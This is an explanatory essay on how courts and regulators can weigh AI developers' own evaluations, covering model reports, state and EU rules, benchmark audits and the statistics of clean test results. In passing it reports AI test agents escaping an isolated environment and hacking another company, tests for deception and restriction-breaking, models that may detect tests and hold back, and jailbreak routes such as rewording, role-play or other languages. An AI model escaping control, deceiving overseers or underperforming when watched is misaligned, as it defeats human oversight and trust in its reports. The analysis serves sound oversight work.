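# How courts and regulators can assess AI developers' own safety and capability evaluations

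## How developers' test results become evidence

Companies that build large AI models test them before release, and often afterwards. They try to find out whether a model could help somebody make a weapon or break into a computer network, whether it refuses such requests, and how it behaves when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Usually the company itself picks the tests, runs them, marks the answers and writes up the results. Such a test is a developer-run evaluation, even when the company pays an outside firm to do the work. The write-up, which includes the company's conclusions about risk, is a model report. Companies usually call the public version a system card.

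Regulators and courts now read these documents too, and often have little other evidence. Kumari reported in November 2026, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that much of the testing still happens inside the companies. A regulator or court assessing a model may therefore first have to assess the developer's own test of it.

### The parts of an evaluation

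An outsider needs to know seven things about an evaluation: the model version, the tasks, the harness, the number of attempts, the grader, the threshold, and the conclusion the company drew. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The grader is the person, program or AI model that decides whether an answer counts as a success.

Anthropic's biology exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, has all seven. The blogger Zvi quotes the central passages of the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The version tested was Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but with looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. The tasks were two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, with 16 participants in each and 16 hours to finish. Teams reported significant operational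 problems with the harness, which Anthropic was inclined to attribute to particular product interfaces and tool use rather than to the model's ability.

Graders then marked the teams' reports, and none so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders also estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other thought that they could not have finished in time without the model. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 falls short of its CB-2 threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defines that threshold as the point where a model can functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon.

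Zvi agrees with that conclusion but complains that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what higher number would have changed it. The complaint seems fair. The estimate of working days rose by almost 80% from one model to the next, while the feasibility scores stayed low. The threshold is written in words, without a numerical cutoff, so someone at Anthropic had to decide which of the two results mattered more.

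The other parts matter because each can change the result while the model stays the same. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that a harm rate is not a property of a model, because what a tester observes depends jointly on the model, the procedure for drawing out harmful behaviour, the scoring rule, the threat model (the assumptions about who attacks and how) and the way the tester samples requests. Researchers use the term elicitation for trying to bring out a model's full ability through better prompts, more tools, further training and repeated tries. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) wants every European model report to include a standard summary of the version tested, the evaluators' access, the elicitation methods, the statistical tests and the hazards covered, so that a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could decide whether the evaluation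 meets its needs without commissioning a duplicate.

The model version is the easiest of these to overlook. Anthropic released its September 2026 model in two configurations. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in high-risk fields, while Mythos 5.1 is for vetted customers and has more permissive safeguards. The company ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos 5.1. In a dispute over what Fable 5.1 gave a member of the public, anyone relying on those results first has to ask whether they also apply to Fable 5.1.

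### Capability, safeguard and propensity evaluations

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. A safeguard evaluation tests whether refusals, filters and monitoring stop harmful use. A propensity evaluation measures what the model tends to do without being told to, such as deceiving people or exceeding its instructions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports both capability and safeguard tests on covert influence operations. To measure capability, the testers scored how effectively a model could plan and run a simulated campaign. They used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training, because refusals would otherwise have hidden its ability. This variant was more capable than Claude Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. To measure safeguards, Anthropic ran long test conversations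 in which a simulated user seeks harmful help. Opus 5.5 improved on biological weapons but got worse on influence operations and on tracking and surveillance. The capability result bears on how much damage a person could do after getting past the refusals, while the safeguard result bears on how hard it is to get past them, so a good safeguard score does not show that the model lacks the ability.

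OpenAI's card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (7 October 2026) covers propensity in its alignment section, with tests titled "Obeying Restrictions", "Respecting Warnings" and "Blocker Deception". These tests concern the model's own conduct, whatever the user intends. The Mythos 5.2 card likewise includes a test of the model's propensity to publish harmful content to public package registries, the sites where programmers download shared code.

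Test results can make a product seem safer or more dangerous than it is. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) without the additional safeguards that it applies in production. In those tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. That result would look damning in a complaint, but it describes the model alone, not the product that customers use.

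### Four routes to a decision-maker

The law may require a report. In the European Union, the AI Act puts duties on the makers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) details one way to meet them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing is voluntary and that a company may show compliance by other means. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the safety part.

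A company that signs gives the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, a model report by the time it puts the model on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it has sent an interim report and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. Since August 2026 the Commission has also had powers to enforce the underlying duties. The contents go well beyond a list of scores:

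- a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, including the safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- all results that bear on the risks, with an account of the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks;
- any available reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, or a justification for having used none.

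The company may redact only what national security law requires. The public sees much less, because companies publish only a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce risk. They may also remove sensitive commercial information from the summary.

California asks for less detail but makes more of it public. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps the company took under its published safety framework. A system card with this information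 is enough. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. The public has no right to see these summaries.

SB 53 defines "catastrophic" risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come through expert-level help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes, or the model's escape from control. A test of how a chatbot answers one suicidal user would fall outside this definition. SB 53 also doesn't set a level of risk above which a company must hold a model back. The company must write, publish and follow a framework, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements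 about catastrophic risk. Statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

A regulator can also demand information about a developer's tests, and what the developer says in response may later appear as an allegation in a complaint. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A coalition of 15 states then demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California served an investigative subpoena in October and that its November complaint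 repeats OpenAI's statement to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

In a lawsuit, either party can submit test results to the court as exhibits. The complaint in Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026) alleges that the chatbot model GPT-4o is a defective product and that its design caused the death of the plaintiff's daughter. The plaintiff seeks damages and a court order requiring reasonable safeguards. In a case like this, the plaintiff could use the developer's tests to show that the company knew of a danger, while the company could use them to show that it looked for danger and found little.

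Finally, someone may allege that a company's public claim was false. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it had suppressed internal safety warnings and deceived users about the dangers of ChatGPT, as AP's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reported. A smaller dispute, which Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026) covered in February, shows more clearly how important a test can be. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that its framework required the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, and that the model had not shown such autonomy. Its evidence was "proxy evaluations", tests of something that stands in for the ability itself, which its internal experts had confirmed.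 The defence could still be right, but an outsider would have to check OpenAI's reading of its own framework, its tests and its experts' judgement of them.

The law firm Cooley's *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026) warns companies that they now face liability for what they tell the public and for what they tell regulators. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require a public transparency report and confidential risk summaries, and it forbids materially false or misleading statements in the summaries.

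### What each decision-maker has to settle

A regulator may only need to know whether the company met a duty. Under SB 53, it checks whether the company published the report, followed its framework and told the truth. Under the European Code, the regulator must also consider whether a risk is acceptable. The company makes that decision first. For the main risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must then add a safety margin to allow for, among other things, tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. The AI Office then examines whether the company's justification is sound.

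Courts apply older legal standards, and a developer's test results matter differently under each. In a negligence claim, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care, so it examines what the company looked for in testing, what it learned and what it did next. In a product liability claim, the court asks whether the product was defective, for instance because its design was unreasonably dangerous or its warnings were inadequate, and in some cases a careful company can still lose. In a deception claim, the court compares the company's statements with the facts, including what its tests could support. The same result may help a company show reasonable care but hurt its defense against a deception claim, if the testing was respectable and the press release overstated the result.

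Four legal terms come up whenever a court handles such evidence. Admissibility is whether the court may consider the evidence. Weight is how much admitted evidence should influence the decision-maker, and an admissible test can still deserve very little. The burden of proof is one side's duty to prove a point, and the standard of proof is how certainly that side must prove it. If the tests leave a point unresolved, the side with the burden loses on it.

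Whether a set of documents is enough to prove a claim can depend on the standard of proof, as SB 53's whistleblower rules illustrate. An employee who sues over retaliation must first show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that retaliation for a protected disclosure contributed to the employer's action. The developer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons.

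### No harmful answer in 300 requests

In a hypothetical case, a developer sends its new model 300 test requests for harmful help, and the grader marks none of the answers as harmful. The developer reports no harmful answers in 300 requests and concludes that the model is safe to release. The AI Office might read that statement in a model report, an attorney general in a subpoena response, a jury in an exhibit, and customers in an advertisement.

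The sentence contains a count and a conclusion, and almost nothing about the other parts of the evaluation. An outsider would have to ask:

- Which version of the model answered, with which filters switched on, and do customers get the same one?
- Who wrote the requests, which kinds of harm do they cover, and had the model seen similar ones in training?
- Was each request a single message, or did the tester keep pressing? (Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November 2026, Kumari reports, that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real use.)
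- How often did the tester try each request, and what tools did the model have?
- Did the model refuse, or did it try to help and fail?
- Who or what graded the answers, by what rule, and how many harmful answers would such a grader miss?
- How common could harmful answers be in ordinary use and still not turn up in 300 tries?
- Did the company fix the number of requests and the pass mark beforehand, and did it run other tests that it left out?
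- How much damage could one harmful answer do, and what level of risk did the company mean by "safe"?
- Can somebody with no stake in the answer see the records and run the test again?

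## What a test score can and cannot prove

Even if a model gave no harmful answers to 300 requests, the conclusion that it is "safe to release" could still be wrong. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains more generally that a company can measure something consistently and report the result accurately, but the result may still not support the conclusion someone draws from it. Getting from a score to a legal conclusion takes four steps, and each needs a premise that the score does not supply.

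| Step | Extra premise | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| From the score to ability on these tasks | The tasks are sound, the grader marks correctly, and the model has not seen the answers | Faulty tasks, grading errors, memorised answers |
| From these tasks to ability in general | The tasks represent the wider ability | Narrow tasks, or tasks that a model can pass by a shortcut |
| From ability to risk in the world | The testers know who will use the model, how, and what harm could follow | Users who behave differently, or a danger that nobody considered |
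| From risk to "safe" or "reasonable care" | There is a standard for acceptable risk or careful conduct, and the evidence meets it | No stated standard, or a test that does not bear on it |

The 300 requests test safeguards, so "ability" here means the ability to withhold harmful help. If the grader was right every time, the model withheld harmful help on all 300 requests. A court or regulator can conclude that the model rarely gives such help only by assuming that the 300 resemble the many requests nobody tried. To conclude that the public faces little risk, it also has to know how hard people will try to get harmful help and how much damage a single harmful answer could do.

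The last step involves a value judgement. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) separates how well the evidence supports an inference from what happens if an institution relies on it. Better testing can improve the evidence, but somebody still has to decide how much harm is tolerable. Reasonable care is a separate matter. A developer could show it by using a sensible test, even if the test later turned out to be misleading. An accurate score might not show reasonable care if the test ignored a danger that the company knew about.

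### Two audits of defective tests

Two audits in 2026 suggest that decision-makers should check whether the score reflects ability on the tasks, even though this looks like the easiest of the four steps.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model proposes a code change, and automated tests check whether it works. OpenAI published the set in 2024, after having three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and filtering out the faulty ones. In February 2026 the company stopped using it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each of these problems and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

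The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one case, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so many correct solutions failed. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

The 59.4% defect rate applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited. These were problems that a strong model kept failing, where one would expect to find the most faults. The rate corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500, and this is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362. That is still a lot, because if nobody could solve those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

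The audit also found a problem that pushed scores up. All the leading models that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some tasks, so they had evidently seen those tasks in training. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its identification number. OpenAI does not estimate the net effect of this leak and the faulty tests, which pushed scores down. It recommended using another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI has since found serious flaws in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks.

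FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch, a research organisation, then had people check them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that by 12 June the check had found errors in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The page also discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

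*FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports that the correction raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly intact. If so, the uncorrected scores were still a fairly good guide to which model was best, but a regulator who compared them with a fixed pass mark could have wrongly placed some models below it.

Problems that reject correct answers make a model look weaker than it is, which in a test of dangerous capabilities would make it look safer. Both audits came from organisations that could inspect the individual problems. An outsider with only the scores could not have found the faults.

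### Construct validity

A test with sound tasks can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into the phenomenon it is meant to measure, a task that stands in for that phenomenon, and a metric that scores the task. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly. Models do significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because the originals had leaked into training data. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K generally valid for grade-school maths, but they are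 more cautious about reading it as a measure of logical reasoning.

The 300 requests might be intended to measure "harmlessness", which Bean and colleagues give as an example of a concept with contested definitions. They might instead measure whether the model recognises certain phrasings. Kaur notes that attackers have got past refusals by putting requests in the past tense, in another language, in code or in a role-play.

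One way to check construct validity is to compare test results with real outcomes. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The disease has visible signs, and researchers could compare the software's results with ophthalmologists' diagnoses. That comparison only supports the claim that the software can detect the disease in such photographs. Showing that it can guide treatment in a particular clinic would require further evidence.

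The equivalent for a refusal test would be a record of what customers asked for after release and what the model gave them. A randomised trial, in which only some participants get the AI model, can show whether access changed what people achieved. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that such a result does not automatically apply to other people, tasks or versions of the model.

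For the worst dangers, there may be no outcomes to compare with test scores. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that could lead to people losing control of an AI system, such as deception and the ability to copy itself. None had high external validity, meaning strong grounds for applying its findings to real use. The reviewers think responsible experiments may be unable to reach that level for the most dangerous properties. The review covered systems available up to mid-2025, so later studies may have done better.

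Experts can also review the tasks. A toxicologist could say whether the requests about poisons cover the steps that stop amateurs or only textbook facts. Reviewers can miss a lot, as the FrontierMath errors show, and they may disagree about what a test measures. In the loss-of-control review, three authors rated each study independently and settled differences by majority vote. Even so, their verdict on situational awareness (roughly, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) was "highly implausible" under conservative scoring and possibly "weakly plausible" under generous scoring. Two competent experts could therefore give a court conflicting readings of the same studies.

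A percentage score alone does not show how hard the tasks were. Burden (2024) observes in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that a system that scores 80% is probably better than one that scores 50%, but that nobody can say how capable either is without knowing what the tasks demand. A human baseline, the result that people get on the same tasks, helps readers interpret the score. If qualified people fail too, the tasks may be defective. If amateurs do just as well without the model, the model adds little danger.

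Many benchmarks are published without evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that they measure what they claim to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% came with any such evidence. 32.4% had a comparison with a human baseline, and 31.2% had a comparison with a more realistic setting. Publication at a respected conference therefore does not guarantee that a benchmark is valid. The review may have missed tests that companies develop and release without peer review, so it does not show how good those tests are.

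### Why success and failure prove different things

A model that breaks into a test computer without help has shown that it can break into that kind of computer, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't, because the testers may have tested it badly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on an ability but not an upper bound.

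GPT-4 Turbo's results on CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity test, show how far a score can understate a model's ability. The model at first exploited only 5% of the test's buffer overflow flaws, a common type of memory error. Researchers then put the same model in a different harness, the software that runs it during the test, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. The 5% was a correct measurement of the model in its first harness, but it was far below the limit of the model's ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it on a given occasion.

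A success needs checking too. The model may have memorised the answer, the testers may have given it hints, or the grader may have been too generous. Once other testers have reproduced the success without those problems, it is hard to argue that the model cannot do the task. People may still disagree about whether it could do the same against a real target.

The claim about upper bounds seems logically right, but courts rarely need proof of that kind. If skilled testers try hard to draw out an ability and fail, the model is less likely to have it, and that could be enough under a more-likely-than-not standard. Barnett and Thiergart themselves accept that testers could in principle rule out misuse if they were better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities, for instance because they had a version of the model without safety training. They doubt that testers currently have that advantage.

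When testers fail to find an ability in a new model, Kaur suggests running the same procedure on a reference model known to have it. If they find the ability there nine times out of ten, the failure is real evidence that the new model lacks it, but if they usually miss it there too, the failure means very little. Kaur says that companies routinely build such reference models but almost never report the result. The method is limited because the new model may recognise the test and hold back in a way that the reference model did not.

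One genuine harmful answer in a safeguard evaluation proves that the safeguards can fail, but they could still fail even if a test produces 300 clean answers. Propensity evaluations sometimes give the model a chance to misbehave while apparently unobserved. If it misbehaves, the testers know that it can, but if it behaves well, it may have detected the test. A party claiming that a model *could* do something therefore has an easier task than a party claiming that it could not. Neither party can establish from one example how *often* it happens. In a large test, a single harmful answer may even be reassuring if the testers had expected several.

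### The dispute over regulation

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that benchmarks cannot serve as a basis for regulation at all. In their view, regulators treat benchmarks like crash tests for cars. Engineers understand the physics of a crash well enough to infer that a car that withstands one at 100 km/h should also withstand one at a lower speed. Nobody has a comparable theory of why a language model answers as it does, so a model that passes one set of prompts may still fail the next prompt.

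To support this, they took 160 dangerous requests from an existing safety benchmark and made 20 versions of each, changing only the surrounding instructions and formatting. They gave all the versions to 11 models and had another AI model grade the 35,200 answers. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5% between versions, and for Mixtral 8x7B it varied by as much as 20%. Qwen2-7B gave advice on smuggling cocaine in response to one version of a request and refused another version.

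The experiment shows that a score from a single wording is unreliable. Benchmarks can still be useful, since the researchers used one to measure the variation, and a regulator could require developers to do the same and report the range. The largest model the researchers tested had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the size of the effect may differ in the leading companies' current products. Testing can also be useful without a theory of what causes the results, just as drug trials can support conclusions about drugs whose mechanism is poorly understood.

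Their argument is stronger when misuse is deliberate. Somebody who wants harmful help can keep rewording a request until it works, whereas a patient in a drug trial does not search for the one dose that will defeat the trial. An average over 20 wordings is therefore a poor guide to the chance that a persistent user will get harmful help.

Stanovsky and colleagues would instead require human oversight and audits of real outputs for high-risk applications, and clear warnings for the rest. This would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which people use for both kinds of application. Audits of real outputs also can't begin until the model is in use, which may be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

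Kaur defends testing, provided developers state which claims a result supports. A result is evidence about real use only if the sample is large enough, the test requests represent real ones, and good behaviour carries over to requests unlike those in the test. Kaur works out the sample-size condition exactly but can only offer measurements for the other two. In one measurement, prompts from two popular sets of harmful requests resembled each other more than three times as much as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came mostly from ordinary use, though, so the test prompts may still be close to what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

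This seems the most useful of the three positions for a court, because it replaces the question of whether the test is any good with one that experts can answer. But Kaur's precise results cover only the effect of sample size. As Kaur acknowledges, without some link between test requests and real ones, a clean result sets no upper limit on how often harm occurs in real use. The 300 requests may then support only the claim that harmful answers are fairly rare for similar requests.

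*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes requiring developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and having outside experts review the justifications. For a model that already exists, the main assumptions are that the testers have considered every relevant way it could cause harm, that their test tasks are good stand-ins for the dangerous ones, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability.

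Failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if a model must be able to do that task before it can do the dangerous one. OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex depends on an assumption of this kind because it relied on proxy evaluations of long-range autonomy. If a model could fail those evaluations and still work independently for long periods, the results would not support the company's conclusion.

Barnett and Thiergart go further, saying that regulation could stop development when a developer cannot justify its assumptions. For high-risk systems, they want a very high probability that the assumptions hold. They also believe that nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions, particularly for AI systems acting on their own. Together, these views are close to a call to halt development now. Whether to halt depends on how much risk society should accept, but a regulator can demand the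 list of assumptions without agreeing with them about that.

### Putting the premises in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe. It sets out the claim, the premises the claim depends on, and the evidence for each premise. Barnett and Thiergart identify two premises that safety cases for AI often use. The first is that if a model does not show an ability in tests, it probably cannot cause harm with it. This is hard to prove because tests can miss an ability the model has. The second is that testers will see warning signs before a dangerous ability develops. This fails if the warning signs and the ability appear at the same time.

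The developer with the 300 requests might start by narrowing its claim. "The model is safe" could become "this version, with its filters on, rarely gives harmful help on the listed topics, and the remaining risk is acceptable". The safety case would then need something like this:

- *Customers get the version that the company tested.* The evidence would be records of the model and filter settings in the test and in the product.
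- *The requests cover the most serious harms on those topics.* Experts could review the list and note what it leaves out.
- *The grader rarely misses a harmful answer.* People could check a sample of the answers independently.
- *Users who rephrase or persist will not do much better.* If each of the 300 requests was a single message in one wording, the test offers almost no evidence for this.
- *The remaining risk is below a stated level.* The company would need an estimate of use and possible damage, and a reason for choosing that level.

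Writing down the premises makes the gap about persistent users easy to see. The company can then run more tests or limit its claim to single messages, though the narrower claim would probably be too weak to support a public release. Mukundan and colleagues propose a similar document, which they call a Validity Case, for AI systems that help decide matters such as hiring and healthcare. It states in advance what the institution should do if the justification fails, such as restrict how it uses the system, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider past decisions. The European Code has a narrower requirement, that developers name the conditions under which their justification would no longer hold.

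A safety case can still be wrong. The developer usually writes it, and its premises will leave out any danger the developer didn't think of, so a reviewer should also work from a list of threats that someone else wrote.

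## How sample size and grading errors limit a claim

The safety case in the example claims that the model "rarely" gives harmful help. If the grader finds no harmful answers among 300, the upper limit on the rate of harmful help is about 1%, at 95% confidence. That limit rises if the requests resemble one another or if the grader misses harmful answers.

### What 300 clean answers rule out

Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to a fraction *p* of requests like these, and the 300 requests are independent, so that a failure on one doesn't make a failure on another more likely. The chance of a clean answer to one request is 1 − *p*, and the chance of 300 clean answers is (1 − *p*)^300. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 74% chance of passing the test. The chance is 22% for a model that fails once in 200 requests and 4.9% for one that fails once in 100.

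By convention, statisticians treat a failure rate as ruled out if it would produce so clean a result less than 5% of the time. Setting the chance at exactly 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound for *n* clean trials:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

With no harmful answers in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99%. The actual rate could be zero, so the bound is not an estimate of it. The bound also doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is lower, because that probability depends on what one had reason to believe about the model before the test. A stricter decision-maker could ask for 99% confidence, which raises the bound to 1.5%. One harmful answer in 300 would have raised the 95% bound only to about 1.6%, so the difference between a perfect record and a nearly perfect one is smaller than it looks.

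A failure rate of 1% would be high for a popular product. In a million such requests, it would mean 10,000 harmful answers.

Kaur's July 2026 preprint, which credits the 3/*n* rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, uses it to calculate how many independent trials without a failure are needed to rule out a chosen failure rate. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 trials, 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995, and 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. Kaur applied this to eight public test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 items. Seven are big enough to rule out a 1% failure rate, but none is big enough to rule out 0.1%.

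For very rare harms, Kaur would require other kinds of evidence instead of bigger tests. That seems right for harms like help with a biological weapon, where a single answer could matter. But testers can also make rare failures more common by attacking the model harder. If skilled attackers can raise the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, then 300 independent attacks have a 95% chance of exposing at least one failure.

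### When 300 requests are not 300 trials

Testers often write a few templates and then vary the wording. Suppose the 300 requests come from 30 templates with 10 variants each. A model that refuses one variant of a template will probably refuse the other nine, so the tenth refusal adds little information.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the variants of a template are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. They divide the sample size by the "design effect", 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of variants per template. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5 and the effective sample size is 300/5.5, or about 55. Putting 55 into the formula gives an upper bound near 5%.

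Kaur warns that this last step is an approximation, because the exact formula requires a whole number of independent trials. A beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between templates, gives about 3.4% on the same assumptions. If ρ were 1, the developer's tests would be equivalent to only 30 independent trials, and the bound would be 9.5%.

A clean result also makes it impossible to estimate ρ from the test, because all 300 answers came out the same. The developer could use a value estimated from an earlier model that failed some of the requests, or report the bound for several values. The 0.5 used here is only an assumption. With a ρ of 0.1, the shortcut gives a bound of about 1.9%.

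Asking the same question several times causes a similar problem. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is the rate that matters most to users.

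Ignoring this kind of repetition can make a result look far more precise than it is. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for analysing evaluations, cites work by Miller in which the correct standard errors (the usual measure of random uncertainty) were sometimes more than three times as large as those typically reported. Using only a ninth of the data would be expected to triple the standard error.

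Trials are even harder to count when the attacker is human. If an expert sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, Kaur counts that as one trial. A second trial would require a different attacker to start again with nothing carried over from the first.

Even if the 300 requests are independent, the developer has to say what population they are a sample of. In AI 800-3, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish "benchmark accuracy", the result on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", the result across the wider population of similar questions. The 1% bound applies to the wider population, so it assumes that the 300 requests are roughly a random sample of it. According to NIST's summary of the publication, *New Report*, some pairs of models differ significantly in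 benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer that doesn't say which one it means can therefore make a result look more certain than it is.

### Repeated attempts

A failure rate per request also understates the chance that a persistent user will get a harmful answer. If each attempt fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one harmful answer in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a failure rate of 0.1%, a user who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting one, yet a model with that rate would pass the 300-request test about three times out of four. At a rate of 1%, which the test only just rules out, a user would have an even chance after 69 attempts.

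A short script can send 1,000 requests, so these numbers are realistic for a determined user. The calculation assumes that failures are spread evenly across requests. If the model instead always fails on a few particular requests and never on the rest, trying many different requests works well, but repeating the same one doesn't help.

The statistical method in AI 800-3, a generalized linear mixed model, can separate the two patterns by splitting the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of reasoning problems about simple tables and a set about logical fallacies, but answered individual table questions more consistently from one try to the next. Two safeguards with equal average failure rates could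 also differ in consistency, so a developer should try each request several times and report both the share of answers that were harmful and the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

So far the grader has been perfect. Real graders make two kinds of mistake, and two percentages describe them. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly harmful answers that the grader flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless answers that it correctly leaves alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

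true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 2% of answers as harmful. Correcting for its errors gives an estimated true rate of 0.01/0.79, or about 1.3%. At that rate, about 127 of 10,000 answers would be harmful. The grader would catch about 101 of them and wrongly flag about 99 of the 9,873 harmless answers, so almost half of its 200 flags would be false alarms. When harmful answers are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can account for a large share of the flags.

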